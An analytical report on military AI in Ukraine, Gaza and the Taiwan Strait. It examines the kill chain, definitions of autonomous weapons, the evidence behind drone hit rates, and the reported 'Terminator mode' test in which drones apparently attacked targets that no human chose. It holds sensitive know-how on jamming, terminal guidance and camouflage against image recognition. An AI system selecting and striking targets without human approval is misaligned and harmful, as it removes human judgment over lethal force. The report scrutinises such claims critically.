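# AI in Ukraine, Gaza and the Taiwan Strait, and what it shows about autonomy in high-stakes decisions

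## The three settings and what autonomy in weapons means

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to help find, choose and attack targets. Much of the public evidence about how this works in practice comes from three settings: Russia's war in Ukraine, where software helps steer drones; Israel's war in Gaza, where software recommended people and buildings to attack; and the Taiwan Strait, where China, Taiwan and the United States are preparing for a possible war. The settings differ in the technology involved and in how much outsiders can learn about it.

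### Ukraine, Gaza and the Taiwan Strait

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Tanks and artillery dominated the first phase. Ukraine, short of armour and aircraft, then turned to cheap unmanned systems for scouting and attack, and Russia did the same on a large scale. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) attributes about 70 percent of Russian casualties to drones but does not give the source of the estimate. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, and Ukraine alone uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Many are small, cheap FPV (first-person-view) drones, which a pilot flies by watching the picture from the drone's camera.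 Jamming, hills or distance can cut the radio link they depend on. Cole (2026), in *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted*, compared maps from May and November 2026 and found little change in the front line, although Ukrainian counterattacks had regained some ground. US-led talks in Abu Dhabi that November produced a prisoner exchange but no progress on territory. On 29 November President Volodymyr Zelensky offered a ceasefire along the current line, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine ready for ceasefire along current front line, Zelensky says*.

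The war in Gaza began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed the territory, led an attack on southern Israel. Gunmen killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israel responded with a bombing campaign and a ground invasion that killed tens of thousands of Palestinians and destroyed much of the territory's housing. A US-brokered ceasefire took effect in October 2025, but Israeli strikes continued after it. Two Israeli software systems, Lavender and Gospel, recommended people and buildings as targets to officers who formally decided. These systems were used in intelligence offices and were not built into munitions. Israel kept foreign reporters from entering Gaza independently for most of the war, so what the public knows about the systems comes largely from Israeli insiders and the military's replies to them.

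Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people. The government in Beijing claims it and has never ruled out taking it by force. Since August 2022 the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has held a series of large exercises around the island, and its aircraft and ships routinely operate nearby. The United States sells Taiwan arms but leaves open whether it would fight to defend the island. American and Taiwanese planners have an idea called "Hellscape", which is to fill the surrounding waters with drones to stop an invasion fleet. No combat data exist for any of this. Budgets, military writings, exercises and war games can show what planners expect, but not what would happen in a war.

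All three settings involve a nuclear-armed state. Russia has a very large nuclear arsenal and Ukraine has none. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, but outside experts treat it as a nuclear power; Hamas has none. Of the three, only a war over Taiwan could set two nuclear-armed states, China and the United States, directly against each other. The field evidence therefore comes from wars in which only one side has nuclear weapons, and none comes from Taiwan, the setting that matters most for nuclear escalation.

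### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the sequence from finding a target to hitting it the "kill chain". Systems are easier to compare if we divide the chain into seven steps: navigate to the area, detect an object, classify it, select it for attack, approve the attack, strike, and assess the result.

With an ordinary FPV drone, people do nearly all of this. The pilot flies the drone to the area, notices a shape on the screen, judges that it is an enemy truck and not a farmer's, and selects it as the target. A commander decides to strike, the pilot flies the drone into the truck, and the crew checks video to see what happened. CSIS counts three to six people for one such hit: the pilot, an operator watching sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and the commander. Onboard software can therefore help in two separate ways, by carrying on when the link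 to the pilot fails and by reducing the number of people needed.

Terminal guidance automates only the last stretch of a drone's flight. The pilot still finds and chooses the target and locks on to it, then onboard software steers the drone the rest of the way, even if jamming has cut the connection. Automatic target recognition helps at an earlier step, finding targets, by marking and labeling vehicles or people in the video. A drone can have one function without the other, but news reports tend to call it an "AI drone" either way.

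A target-recommendation system is a kind of decision-support system. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace decision-support systems back to the 1970s, when they used hand-built decision trees. Newer ones learn patterns from large datasets, which can include images, intercepted calls and social-media posts, and can rank options for a commander. The software detects and classifies possible targets and proposes a selection. A person then approves or rejects it, and a separate weapon carries out the strike. That weapon may be an ordinary bomb dropped from a crewed aircraft, with no autonomy beyond its guidance.

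Once someone switches it on, an autonomous weapon carries out every step from detecting a target to striking it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites an example that dates back to the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone, which detects enemy radar emissions and attacks their source. Whoever launches the Harpy chooses the area and time of the attack, but not which radar it hits.

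| Step | FPV drone with terminal guidance | Target-recommendation system | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Pilot, until the lock-on | Not part of the system | Software |
| Detect | Pilot, sometimes with software | Software | Software |
| Classify | Pilot, sometimes with software | Software | Software |
| Select | Pilot | Software proposes, a person formally decides | Software |
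| Approve | Pilot or commander | Officer | A person activates the weapon; nobody approves the particular target |
| Strike | Software steers the last stretch | A separate weapon and its crew | Software |
| Assess | Crew, from video | Analysts, sometimes with software | People, if they have a view of the result |

The kind of mistake software can make depends on its place in the chain. A fault in terminal guidance sends the drone into a tree or a nearby vehicle. If a recommendation system selects the wrong house, a bomb can hit that house accurately, and nothing about the strike will reveal the error. A hit rate therefore measures only the strike step, so a drone that reaches a farmer's truck mistaken for a military target still counts as a hit. Wood and colleagues make the same point about the wider debate, where objections to one type of military AI often do not apply to another.

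### How much judgment "human in the loop" contains

A weapon has a human *in* the loop if a person must approve each attack, and a human *on* the loop if it proceeds unless a person stops it. These phrases come from academic and public discussion. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the 2023 revision of the US rules, noted that "human in the loop" had never appeared in US Defense Department policy. The department requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. The US government deliberately leaves "appropriate" flexible, so that it can vary with the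 weapon and the circumstances.

"In the loop" therefore establishes little more than that somebody said yes. It leaves out how long that person had, what evidence they saw, whether they could realistically have refused, and whether the yes applied to one target or a batch. An FPV pilot without terminal guidance watches the target until just before impact and can turn the drone away if a child appears. An officer who approves an entry on a recommended list may see the system's output and a summary of reasons, but no live picture. Both are in the loop, but the officer is more exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence should raise doubt. Wood and colleagues list this bias among the common objections to decision-support systems. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* gives a stricter account of control, which requires a user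 who understands both the system and its surroundings, and operation at human speed. On that account, human input earlier in the process cannot replace control during use.

An approval can also become outdated before the weapon reaches its target. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade launches drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. This raises the question of whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. A person did approve the attack, but on a formation that has since broken up.

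The same drone can be in either category, depending on how its owner runs it, and the owner can change the setting. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but according to Just Security, its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target. Losing the radio link creates an obvious temptation to change the setting. The U.S. Department of Defense's original 2012 rules expressly prohibited a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that lost communications from selecting targets that no authorised human had already chosen.

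### Two definitions, and a proposal to widen them

States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. Most of the discussion relies on two definitions, one from the Pentagon and one from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which governs how the US military develops and fields such weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". The 2012 version used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) drew attention to the missing word, but the change does little because the directive defines an operator as a person. A weapon that an operator can override still counts as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further input.

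The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on what counts as "selecting" a target. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Its software may acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, set the moment of firing and provide terminal guidance, as long as the operator decides what to attack. A specific target group means something like one particular formation of tanks, not a general class such as every tank of a certain model. A weapon sent to find and attack any member of such a class is autonomous.

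The label affects what approval a weapon needs. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects. The directive does not ban any weapons outright, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

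The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) starts from nearly the same test, whether the weapon selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when information from its sensors (heat, shape, movement, a radar signal) matches a generalised "target profile". This troubles the ICRC because, as it says elsewhere, the user does not choose or even know the specific target, or the precise time and place of the attack. By March 2026 the ICRC (2026) had adopted wording very close to the American text, including the phrase "once activated".

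The Pentagon's and the ICRC's definitions agree on most weapons. Both count a drone that searches for anything matching a tank's profile as an autonomous weapon, but not a drone that homes in on a truck its pilot chose. They disagree on mines, which the ICRC counts as crude autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's directive excludes from its scope. The directive sorts weapons for internal review, while the ICRC wants states to agree on binding prohibitions and restrictions. Except for mines, according to the ICRC, militaries currently tend to use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present and nearly always with a supervisor who can intervene.

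Both definitions leave out the kind of software that Israel used in Gaza. The ICRC treats decision-support tools separately, and the directive covers only weapon systems. Bondar and Mande criticize this gap in their CSIS paper. They argue that the American test concerns a function rather than an object, so software selects and engages targets if it combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when and what to strike, whether it runs inside a drone or on a server that commands a thousand drones. They would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, in a munition or in the software directing the force, that can select and engage targets once activated without further intervention by a human operator. They wrote the paper in response to NSPM-11, a White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year.

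Their main example is Delta, the Ukrainian battlefield-management software that began in 2016 as a volunteers' digital map and now draws on drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send through chatbots. They say Delta builds a shared picture of the battlefield and coordinates units. They expect this layer of software to handle autonomous decisions across the whole chain "eventually", so their argument is partly a forecast.

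The proposal's wording also leaves its scope unclear. The proposed definition keeps the old condition that no human operator intervenes further. An officer who approves each entry on a machine-made list does intervene, however briefly, so the definition would exclude the system that made the list. Yet Bondar and Mande also write that any agent whose actions can lead to a kill would come within the directive's scope, which would include that system. The narrower of these two proposals covers future software that commands weapons by itself. The systems reported from Gaza would fall only under the broader one, which would need a new test of how much weight to give a human approval. The Just Security article, from July 2026, is more cautious. It would keep the existing categories, tighten the meaning of "specific target group", and have the Pentagon state where AI agents that plan and carry out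 military actions belong.

### Who produces the evidence

Secrecy affects nearly every source on these systems. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their survey rest on educated guesswork, and that journalists often seem to repeat the marketing of Palantir, a US data-analysis company, without scrutiny. According to Just Security, manufacturers describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. Claims that a drone is "fully autonomous" or that a human is always in charge may therefore reflect a sales pitch.

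| Kind of evidence | Who produces it | Their interest in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Field performance figures, such as hit rates | Manufacturers, military units, defence ministries | Sales, funding and foreign aid all favour high numbers |
| Reports of single incidents | Intelligence services, UN investigators, journalists | A belligerent gains from making the enemy look reckless or its own side look advanced; a journalist gains from a "first" |
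| Insider testimony | Serving or former personnel, usually through reporters | Conscience, grievance or a wish to shift blame; anonymity protects them and hinders checking |
| Official statements | Armed forces and governments | To defend the legality of attacks and protect secrets |
| Budgets and procurement plans | Ministries and legislatures | To justify spending; the figures show intentions, not performance |
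| Military writings and exercises | Officers, military academies, general staffs | To advance a doctrine or a career, and to impress or mislead an adversary |
| War games | Think tanks and armed forces | Sponsors often have a stake in a policy, and the designers' assumptions shape the outcome |
| Experiments and surveys | Academic and institute researchers | Publication favours striking effects; participants face no real danger |

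## Reported hit rates of AI-guided drones in Ukraine

In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported that terminal guidance software raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. This is the best-known performance figure from the war in Ukraine, and manufacturers make similar claims. An improvement is plausible because the software can finish an attack after jamming has cut the pilot's link. The size of the improvement is much less certain because Bondar's numbers come from interviews, not published mission records.

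### Why jamming created the demand

Ukraine turned to small drones partly because it had far less artillery than Russia. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, Serhii Skoryk of Kvertus, a Kyiv electronic-warfare company, says that a missile costs perhaps a million dollars, which would buy 10,000 drones. At that price an army can afford to lose most of its drones, as Ukraine did. In Bondar's CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, frontline operators say that small, cheap FPV drones succeed on only 10 to 15 percent of missions, though highly skilled pilots typically reach 30 to 50 percent.

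Jamming accounts for many of the failures. A jammer broadcasts strong radio noise on the frequencies that carry the pilot's commands or the drone's satellite navigation. Bondar describes Russian troops using two kinds. Portable jammers, placed beside valuable equipment, cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres and cut the pilot off from the drone during its final approach. Large, generator-powered jammers disrupt much wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones as well. Even a working link can lag by two or three seconds, which makes it harder to hit a moving target such as a truck.

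Terminal guidance works best against portable jammers. If the pilot can lock on from outside the jammer's radius, the drone no longer needs the link once it is inside. Terminal guidance helps less against wide-area jamming, because the link may fail before the pilot has found a target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports that in the summer of 2024 the head of one Ukrainian drone manufacturer complained that Russia had put jammers along the front line rather than next to targets, so pilots struggled to stay connected from launch.

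### From the pilot's choice to impact

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, a field report from October 2026, describes a demonstration on a test field outside Kyiv. A pilot with the call sign Professor flew a drone made by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, while an employee drove a car along a dirt road. Professor selected the car, and a red flash on his monitor confirmed the lock. He then let go of the control stick, and the drone, which carried no explosive, flew itself to the car. The software takes over for the last 500 metres.

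After the lock, the software repeatedly finds the chosen object in the latest camera image, compares its position with the drone's course and corrects the flight until impact. In a version that The Fourth Law demonstrated to CSIS, one algorithm tracked the target and another flew the drone, while a neural network updated the target's outline as it moved. With some systems, the pilot can still adjust the drone's course while the link lasts, for instance towards a tank's thinner armour. Once the link is lost, the pilot cannot correct the attack or call it off.

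Simple trackers follow a patch of pixels and can lose a vehicle when it drives through shadow or past trees. In the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, says his software recognises the object itself and so keeps tracking it through such changes. Recognising a vehicle from one image to the next is a much narrower task than judging whether to attack it. The pilot has already made that judgment, so the weapon is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

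NPR's reporter watched a flight that the manufacturer arranged away from the front. The flight is good evidence that the function exists and works as its makers describe, but it doesn't provide a hit rate.

### Where the 70–80 percent figure comes from

Earlier attempts had gone badly. In autumn 2023 reports credited both Russia and Ukraine with drones that homed in on targets by themselves, but Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn’t*, from early 2024, found no measurable effect after more than four months of trials at the front. Videos from Russia's Lancet loitering munition had shown a "target locked" notice. In February 2024 the freelance journalist David Hambling saw that it was missing from new clips and concluded that Russia had withdrawn the lock-on feature. Other experts thought he was probably right, though no outsider could confirm it. The Institute for the Study of War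 describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locks on to an armoured vehicle, veers away at the last moment and hits a pile of debris.

Bondar wrote in her report a year later that success rates had risen three- to fourfold, and that one or two drones could often do what had taken eight or nine. The commonly quoted distance for the autonomous part of the flight, the last 100 to 1,000 metres, comes from Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025), which drew on an interview with her.

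Her study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. On the hit rates, she writes that multiple interviewees from different military organisations and companies "agreed that these figures are correct", but she gives no number of missions, period or dataset. Their agreement has some value, since people in separate organisations would notice if the guidance did nothing. But they could also have been repeating an estimate already circulating in a small industry, and some of them sold the product.

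The drones-per-target figure adds no independent support for the hit rates because it can be estimated from them. If each drone hits with probability *p*, a unit needs 1/*p* drones per hit on average. That is five to ten drones at 10–20 percent and about 1.3 at 75 percent, which roughly matches the reported "eight or nine" and "one or two."

These figures have been repeated for longer than their source justifies. In April 2026, The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* presented them as current performance, although they were thirteen months old and the equipment had changed many times since.

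The Fourth Law's own claims look similar. In September 2025, Azhnyuk told UNITED24 Media that his module had made strikes two to four times as effective and added only 10 percent to the cost. He told the Kyiv Independent of a rise from 20 to 80 percent, based on preliminary results from one brigade. That rise is fourfold, so the top of the company's range may rest on one unit's early results.

Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* (2025) quotes a commander in Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Michael". He had tried an AI-guided drone system a couple of times and called the results "quite inconclusive". The software could lock on only if the target stood out sharply from its background. He added that a skilled pilot with well-configured equipment could also reach an 80 percent hit rate.

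### How many drones a hit takes

A commander needs to know the hit rate to decide how many drones to send. If each drone hits with probability *p*, and one drone's result doesn't affect another's, then all *n* drones miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If terminal guidance raises each drone's success rate from 15 to 75 percent, a commander who wants at least a 90 percent chance of hitting a particular truck would need two drones instead of fifteen. On these assumptions, two guided drones would give a 93.75 percent chance of a hit, and fifteen without guidance would give 91.3 percent. Using fewer drones saves money on hardware, and it also saves crews' time and reduces their exposure to attack.

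The assumption that attempts are independent is weak, because a jammer beside the truck affects every radio-controlled drone that comes near it, and bad weather affects every camera in the area. During a training-field test that the Kyiv Independent watched, light rain blurred a self-guiding drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered. УНІАН's *Має банк памʼяті*, a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, states that the software's performance depends on weather, terrain and the electronic environment.

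Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War says in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* (2026) that Russia put different paint and tyres on its aircraft to confuse image recognition. If one drone fails to recognise a repainted aircraft, another running the same software will probably fail too.

The effect on the calculation is large. If jamming stops every drone on three missions out of four, and each drone has a 60 percent chance of hitting on the fourth, the average is still 15 percent, but fifteen drones give the commander a 25 percent chance of at least one hit instead of 91 percent. If fog or rain defeats every guided drone on one mission in six, and each drone has a 90 percent chance on the others, the average is still 75 percent, but two drones give an 82.5 percent chance of at least one hit, and no number of drones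 can raise it above 83.3 percent.

| Assumption | 2 drones | 5 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% each, independent | 28% | 56% | 91% |
| 15% on average, jamming stops all drones on three missions in four | 21% | 25% | 25% |
| 75% each, independent | 94% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 75% on average, weather stops all drones on one mission in six | 82.5% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

These splits are hypothetical, and real crews can watch the first drone miss and wait for the rain to stop. Still, they show that a commander cannot work out how many drones to send from an average hit rate alone. They also suggest that the simple sum may understate the value of terminal guidance in one respect. If jamming makes ordinary drones fail together, sending more of them achieves little, but a drone that no longer needs the link avoids that shared cause of failure.

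### Problems with the hit rates

In a fair test, the same pilots would fly the same drones, with guidance switched on for a random half of the missions, and every launch would be counted. None of the published figures comes from such a test, so other differences between guided and unguided missions could explain part of the gap in hit rates.

Selection is the most obvious of these. AI-guided drones made up only about half a percent of the drones Ukraine contracted for in 2024, based on the purchases Bondar could confirm. If the units that got them were better than average, or saved them for large vehicles in clear weather, their hit rate would have been higher even without AI guidance. The choice of baseline matters just as much. Skilled pilots hit 30–50 percent of the time, so a rate of 70–80 percent is 1.4 to 2.7 times as high, not three or four times. The software may still be very useful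 to an army short of skilled pilots if it makes average pilots as good as experts, even if the experts gain nothing from it. Bondar reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.

It is also unclear what the percentages are measured against. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, loses 40 on the way, locks on with the other 60 and hits with 45. The hit rate is 75 percent counted from lock-on and 45 percent counted from launch. The difference could be substantial in practice. A Ukrainian manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War said in May 2025 that Ukrainian forces had trouble getting camera-guided quadcopters within range of a target at all. The meaning of "hit" is also imprecise. Bondar explains that operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", close enough that it will probably hit a tank but not necessarily its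 weak point. A disabled tank and a destroyed one may both count as successes.

Merlin Hipp of the German company Lancelot Systems told Euromaidan Press that his model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty. This figure, shown on screen beside a picture of a vehicle, is the software's confidence in its own classification. It is not a hit rate, because a drone can classify a tank correctly and still miss it.

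In September 2026 Ukraine's Defence Ministry and Brave1, the government's defence-technology accelerator, tested seven manufacturers' guidance systems under one set of rules. According to Цензор.НЕТ's *Міноборони та Brave1 випробували дрони з ШІ-донаведенням*, each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for purchase.

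Three attempts are too few to establish any one maker's hit rate. A system that hits half the time would pass such a test half the time, and one that hits 75 percent of the time would pass about 84 percent of the time. The combined result is stronger evidence of a hit rate well above half on a test range, because if all seven systems had a true rate of 50 percent, six or more would pass only about 6 percent of the time. However, the published rules mention no jamming and no manually flown drones for comparison. An earlier ministry trial, in April 2026, included several kinds of jamming. Eight makers' FPV drones flew up to 25 kilometres, but the ministry said only that some of them completed every task, according to LB.ua's *Міноборони протестувало нове покоління FPV-дронів* (2026).

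With the September results, the ministry also announced that hits using AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, which Defense Daily reported in *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. The increase is evidence of wider use, but it does not show whether the hit rate improved, because the figure does not include how many drones Ukraine launched. If launches also rose tenfold, the hit rate stayed the same.

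Fibre-optic control, rather than AI guidance, may explain some of the improvement. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it. Video and commands travel through the cable, so there is no radio link to jam and the pilot keeps control until impact. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but the technology is simple. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who used to chair Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press (2025) that Ukraine's industry had concentrated on AI targeting while Russia scaled up fibre optics, which turned out "far more effective". Both kinds of drone spread during the same period, so comparing a unit's results before and after cannot separate the effects of software, cable, better cameras and practice. Comparing AI-guided drones with fibre-optic ones would be more useful, because both get round jamming and any remaining difference would come mostly from how well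 the software flies the drone.

### Interceptors and strikes on supply roads

Guidance software may be better suited to two newer uses than to its original one. One is intercepting Shahed-type drones, the long-range, one-way attack drones of Iranian design that Russia regularly sends against Ukrainian cities. Ukraine sends small, fast drones to ram them or explode beside them. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that software should be far better than a person at the final pursuit, because Shaheds have begun to manoeuvre and a remote pilot must cope with signal delay and cannot feel gusts of wind. Ukraine also has a vast area to defend and few operators.

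At the time of that article, most Ukrainian interceptors still lacked AI, according to Azhnyuk, who contrasted them with Merops, an interceptor from a company owned by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. By September 2026, РБК-Україна's *Дрон сам знаходить і знищує ціль* reported that interceptors relied on AI more and more. The operator locks on to the Shahed, and the interceptor then pursues it on its own through bad weather or jamming. A drone against open sky also nearly meets "Michael's" condition for a reliable lock, that the target stand out from its background. This is reason to expect good results, but none of these reports gives an interception rate with and without the software.

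The strikes on Russian supply roads drew more attention. The military journalist David Axe reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) that from spring 2026 Ukraine used fixed-wing drones with AI targeting against convoys up to about 150 miles behind the contested zone. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) relays the BBC's account of one type, the Hornet. Nick Brown of the defence-intelligence company Janes said that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area over 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets "as they find them". If so, the software does more than terminal guidance, and it is unclear who selects the target.

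One expert told UNN, for *Without GPS and constant communication*, that AI target recognition is visible practically every time Ukrainian units show long-range strikes on Russian logistics. Videos of burning trucks appear week after week, so the strikes are hard to dismiss as marketing. But the videos are a poor basis for a hit rate, because units choose what to show and have little reason to publish misses.

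Some strikes may have been possible only with AI guidance. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex described hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and said that without the guidance "we simply could not hit it". A hit rate does not capture this extension of a unit's reach. If crews use better drones to attempt harder targets, their average hit rate could fall even as the drones become more useful.

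### Whether AI has changed the battlefield

The Institute for the Study of War reported on 2 June 2025 that neither side was using AI drones at scale and that both had turned to fibre-optic drones while the software matured. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested camera-guided drones for almost two years still called the technology "raw". He said it normally worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances but performed poorly on the small quadcopters at the front, especially against moving targets. That September, a pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade also called it "raw" in an interview with Euromaidan Press, and said the system could not handle, for example, a vehicle on uneven ground.

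By April 2026 the complaints had shifted from steering to recognition. An officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests the software regularly failed to spot tanks that human pilots could see. Stepanenko said that automatic decision-making was still missing. Operators' experience varied. *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, an October report by Мартищенко for Radio Svoboda, quoted one who was delighted that the AI could spot a target a kilometre away that he might not see.

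Axe made the opposite case in July 2026, arguing that AI guidance had "largely solved" the jamming problem that disillusioned FPV pilots in 2024 and early 2025, and that guided mid-range drones might prove decisive. George Barros, also of the Institute for the Study of War, took the strikes on supply lines as evidence that the war was "not a stalemate". Yet the front line barely moved between May and November 2026. Axe's forecast remains unconfirmed, but it could still prove right, because longer and more dangerous supply routes could weaken an army for months before the front line moves.

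Bondar's 2025 figures had done much for the technology's reputation. On 30 November 2026 she told a webinar that drones able to operate with little or no human intervention still fell short of their promise, Defense Daily reported the next day. This is consistent with her 2025 report, which concluded that full autonomy was absent from the battlefield and that people made the decisions to attack.

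The two sceptical statements disputed different claims. In June 2025 the institute doubted that even limited guidance was in wide use or worked well on small drones. By late 2026 Ukraine's forces were using more than 70 AI-based systems to strike targets, by the ministry's count. Six manufacturers had passed a test against moving vehicles, the task pilots had complained about, and fixed-wing drones were hitting convoys far behind the front. Bondar still found the systems' ability to operate without people inadequate. In October 2026 the Ukrainian Council of Gunsmiths, an arms-industry group, told РБК-Україна for *Рік до війни без людей* that a commander or operator still makes the final decision to fire in most combat systems.

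Bondar also described the spread of AI in drones as part of a continuing race between Russia and Ukraine over radio communications. A hit rate from early 2025 therefore reflects the jammers, decoys and camouflage Russia was using then, and it has had good reason to change them since.

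## Reports of attacks made without a human decision in Ukraine

In 2026 two people reported that drones in the war in Ukraine had attacked targets that no human chose. A Ukrainian executive described a secret Ukrainian test from 2024, and Kateryna Bondar of CSIS concluded from captured hardware that Russia had probably fielded a fully autonomous drone. Each claim has two parts, that an attack took place and that software selected the target. Wreckage and bodies can establish the attack, but they provide almost no evidence of how the target was selected. A case can reasonably be called confirmed only if someone independent has checked evidence on both parts. It is probable if physical evidence suggests, but does not prove, that software selected the target, and unconfirmed if it depends on someone's account.

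### The "Terminator mode" test

The Ukrainian claim became public on 10 June 2026, when New Scientist quoted Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the drone maker Aero Center. He told the magazine at a press event at the Ukrainian embassy in Britain that Ukrainian forces had launched ten quadcopters near the eastern cities of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the launch to around mid-2024, and according to РБК-Україна, the test took place during a Ukrainian counterattack.

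The drones flew a pre-programmed three to five kilometres to the front in about ten minutes, then switched to "Terminator mode", in which onboard AI searched a set area and attacked what it found. The crews had no link to the drones and no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

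So nobody watched the attacks. Crews later sent ordinary piloted drones over the area and found what Kokhanovskyy called "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Niles's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* retells this as two dead soldiers, and dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* as several.

The claim that the autonomous drones killed these men is an inference. *Potrjeno* (2026), an article in the Slovenian outlet Siol.net, explains that it rests on how much the scene looked like others where ordinary Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers. But ordinary drones were also attacking Russian troops on that part of the front, so the resemblance doesn't show which kind of drone killed these men. Pictures of the spot from just before the test would help, as would a record of what else Ukrainian forces fired at it. The article also says the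 drones flew without cameras, which is hard to reconcile with software that looks for targets. They probably had cameras but no video link.

At least some of the ten drones are unaccounted for. If one drone hit each soldier and one hit the truck, about seven others crashed, missed, found nothing or hit something that nobody recorded. Those flights matter most for judging the safety of a weapon that attacks whatever it finds. Three hits in ten would also put the software at the low end of the 30 to 50 percent hit rate that Bondar's sources gave for skilled pilots. Ten drones on one day are too few to show whether keeping humans in the loop has military value, though one academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown that it does.

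Kokhanovskyy's account may be second-hand, because the Ukrainian military ran the test, according to dev.ua. Niles describes the drones as "his aircraft", but Siol.net reports that Kokhanovskyy stressed they were not Aero Center's. He has a commercial interest in the subject, since his company is developing ALITA, a highly automated battery of 64 interceptor drones. But he described the test as a one-off that legal restrictions had ended, which would be an unusual way to promote a product, and his story embarrassed the government whose embassy was hosting him. Ukrainian military officials did not answer New Scientist's questions about the test, and Kyiv has not confirmed it.

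Even so, reports soon stated the claim with more certainty, with no new evidence to explain the change. New Scientist's headline, which appears in Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), presents the killings as fact, although the summary beneath it attributes the story to a senior industry figure. A day later, OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, called it the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing human deaths in combat. The OECD notes that such entries do not represent its official views. The Siol.net headline means "Confirmed".

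The test is unconfirmed but plausible. Software that detects vehicles and people already existed in 2024, and a drone that can steer itself to a locked target can also steer itself to one that software has detected. Confirming the test would require the unit's name, the date, the drones' settings, any images they stored, and timestamped images of the area from before and after. Ukraine's armed forces could release most of this evidence if it exists.

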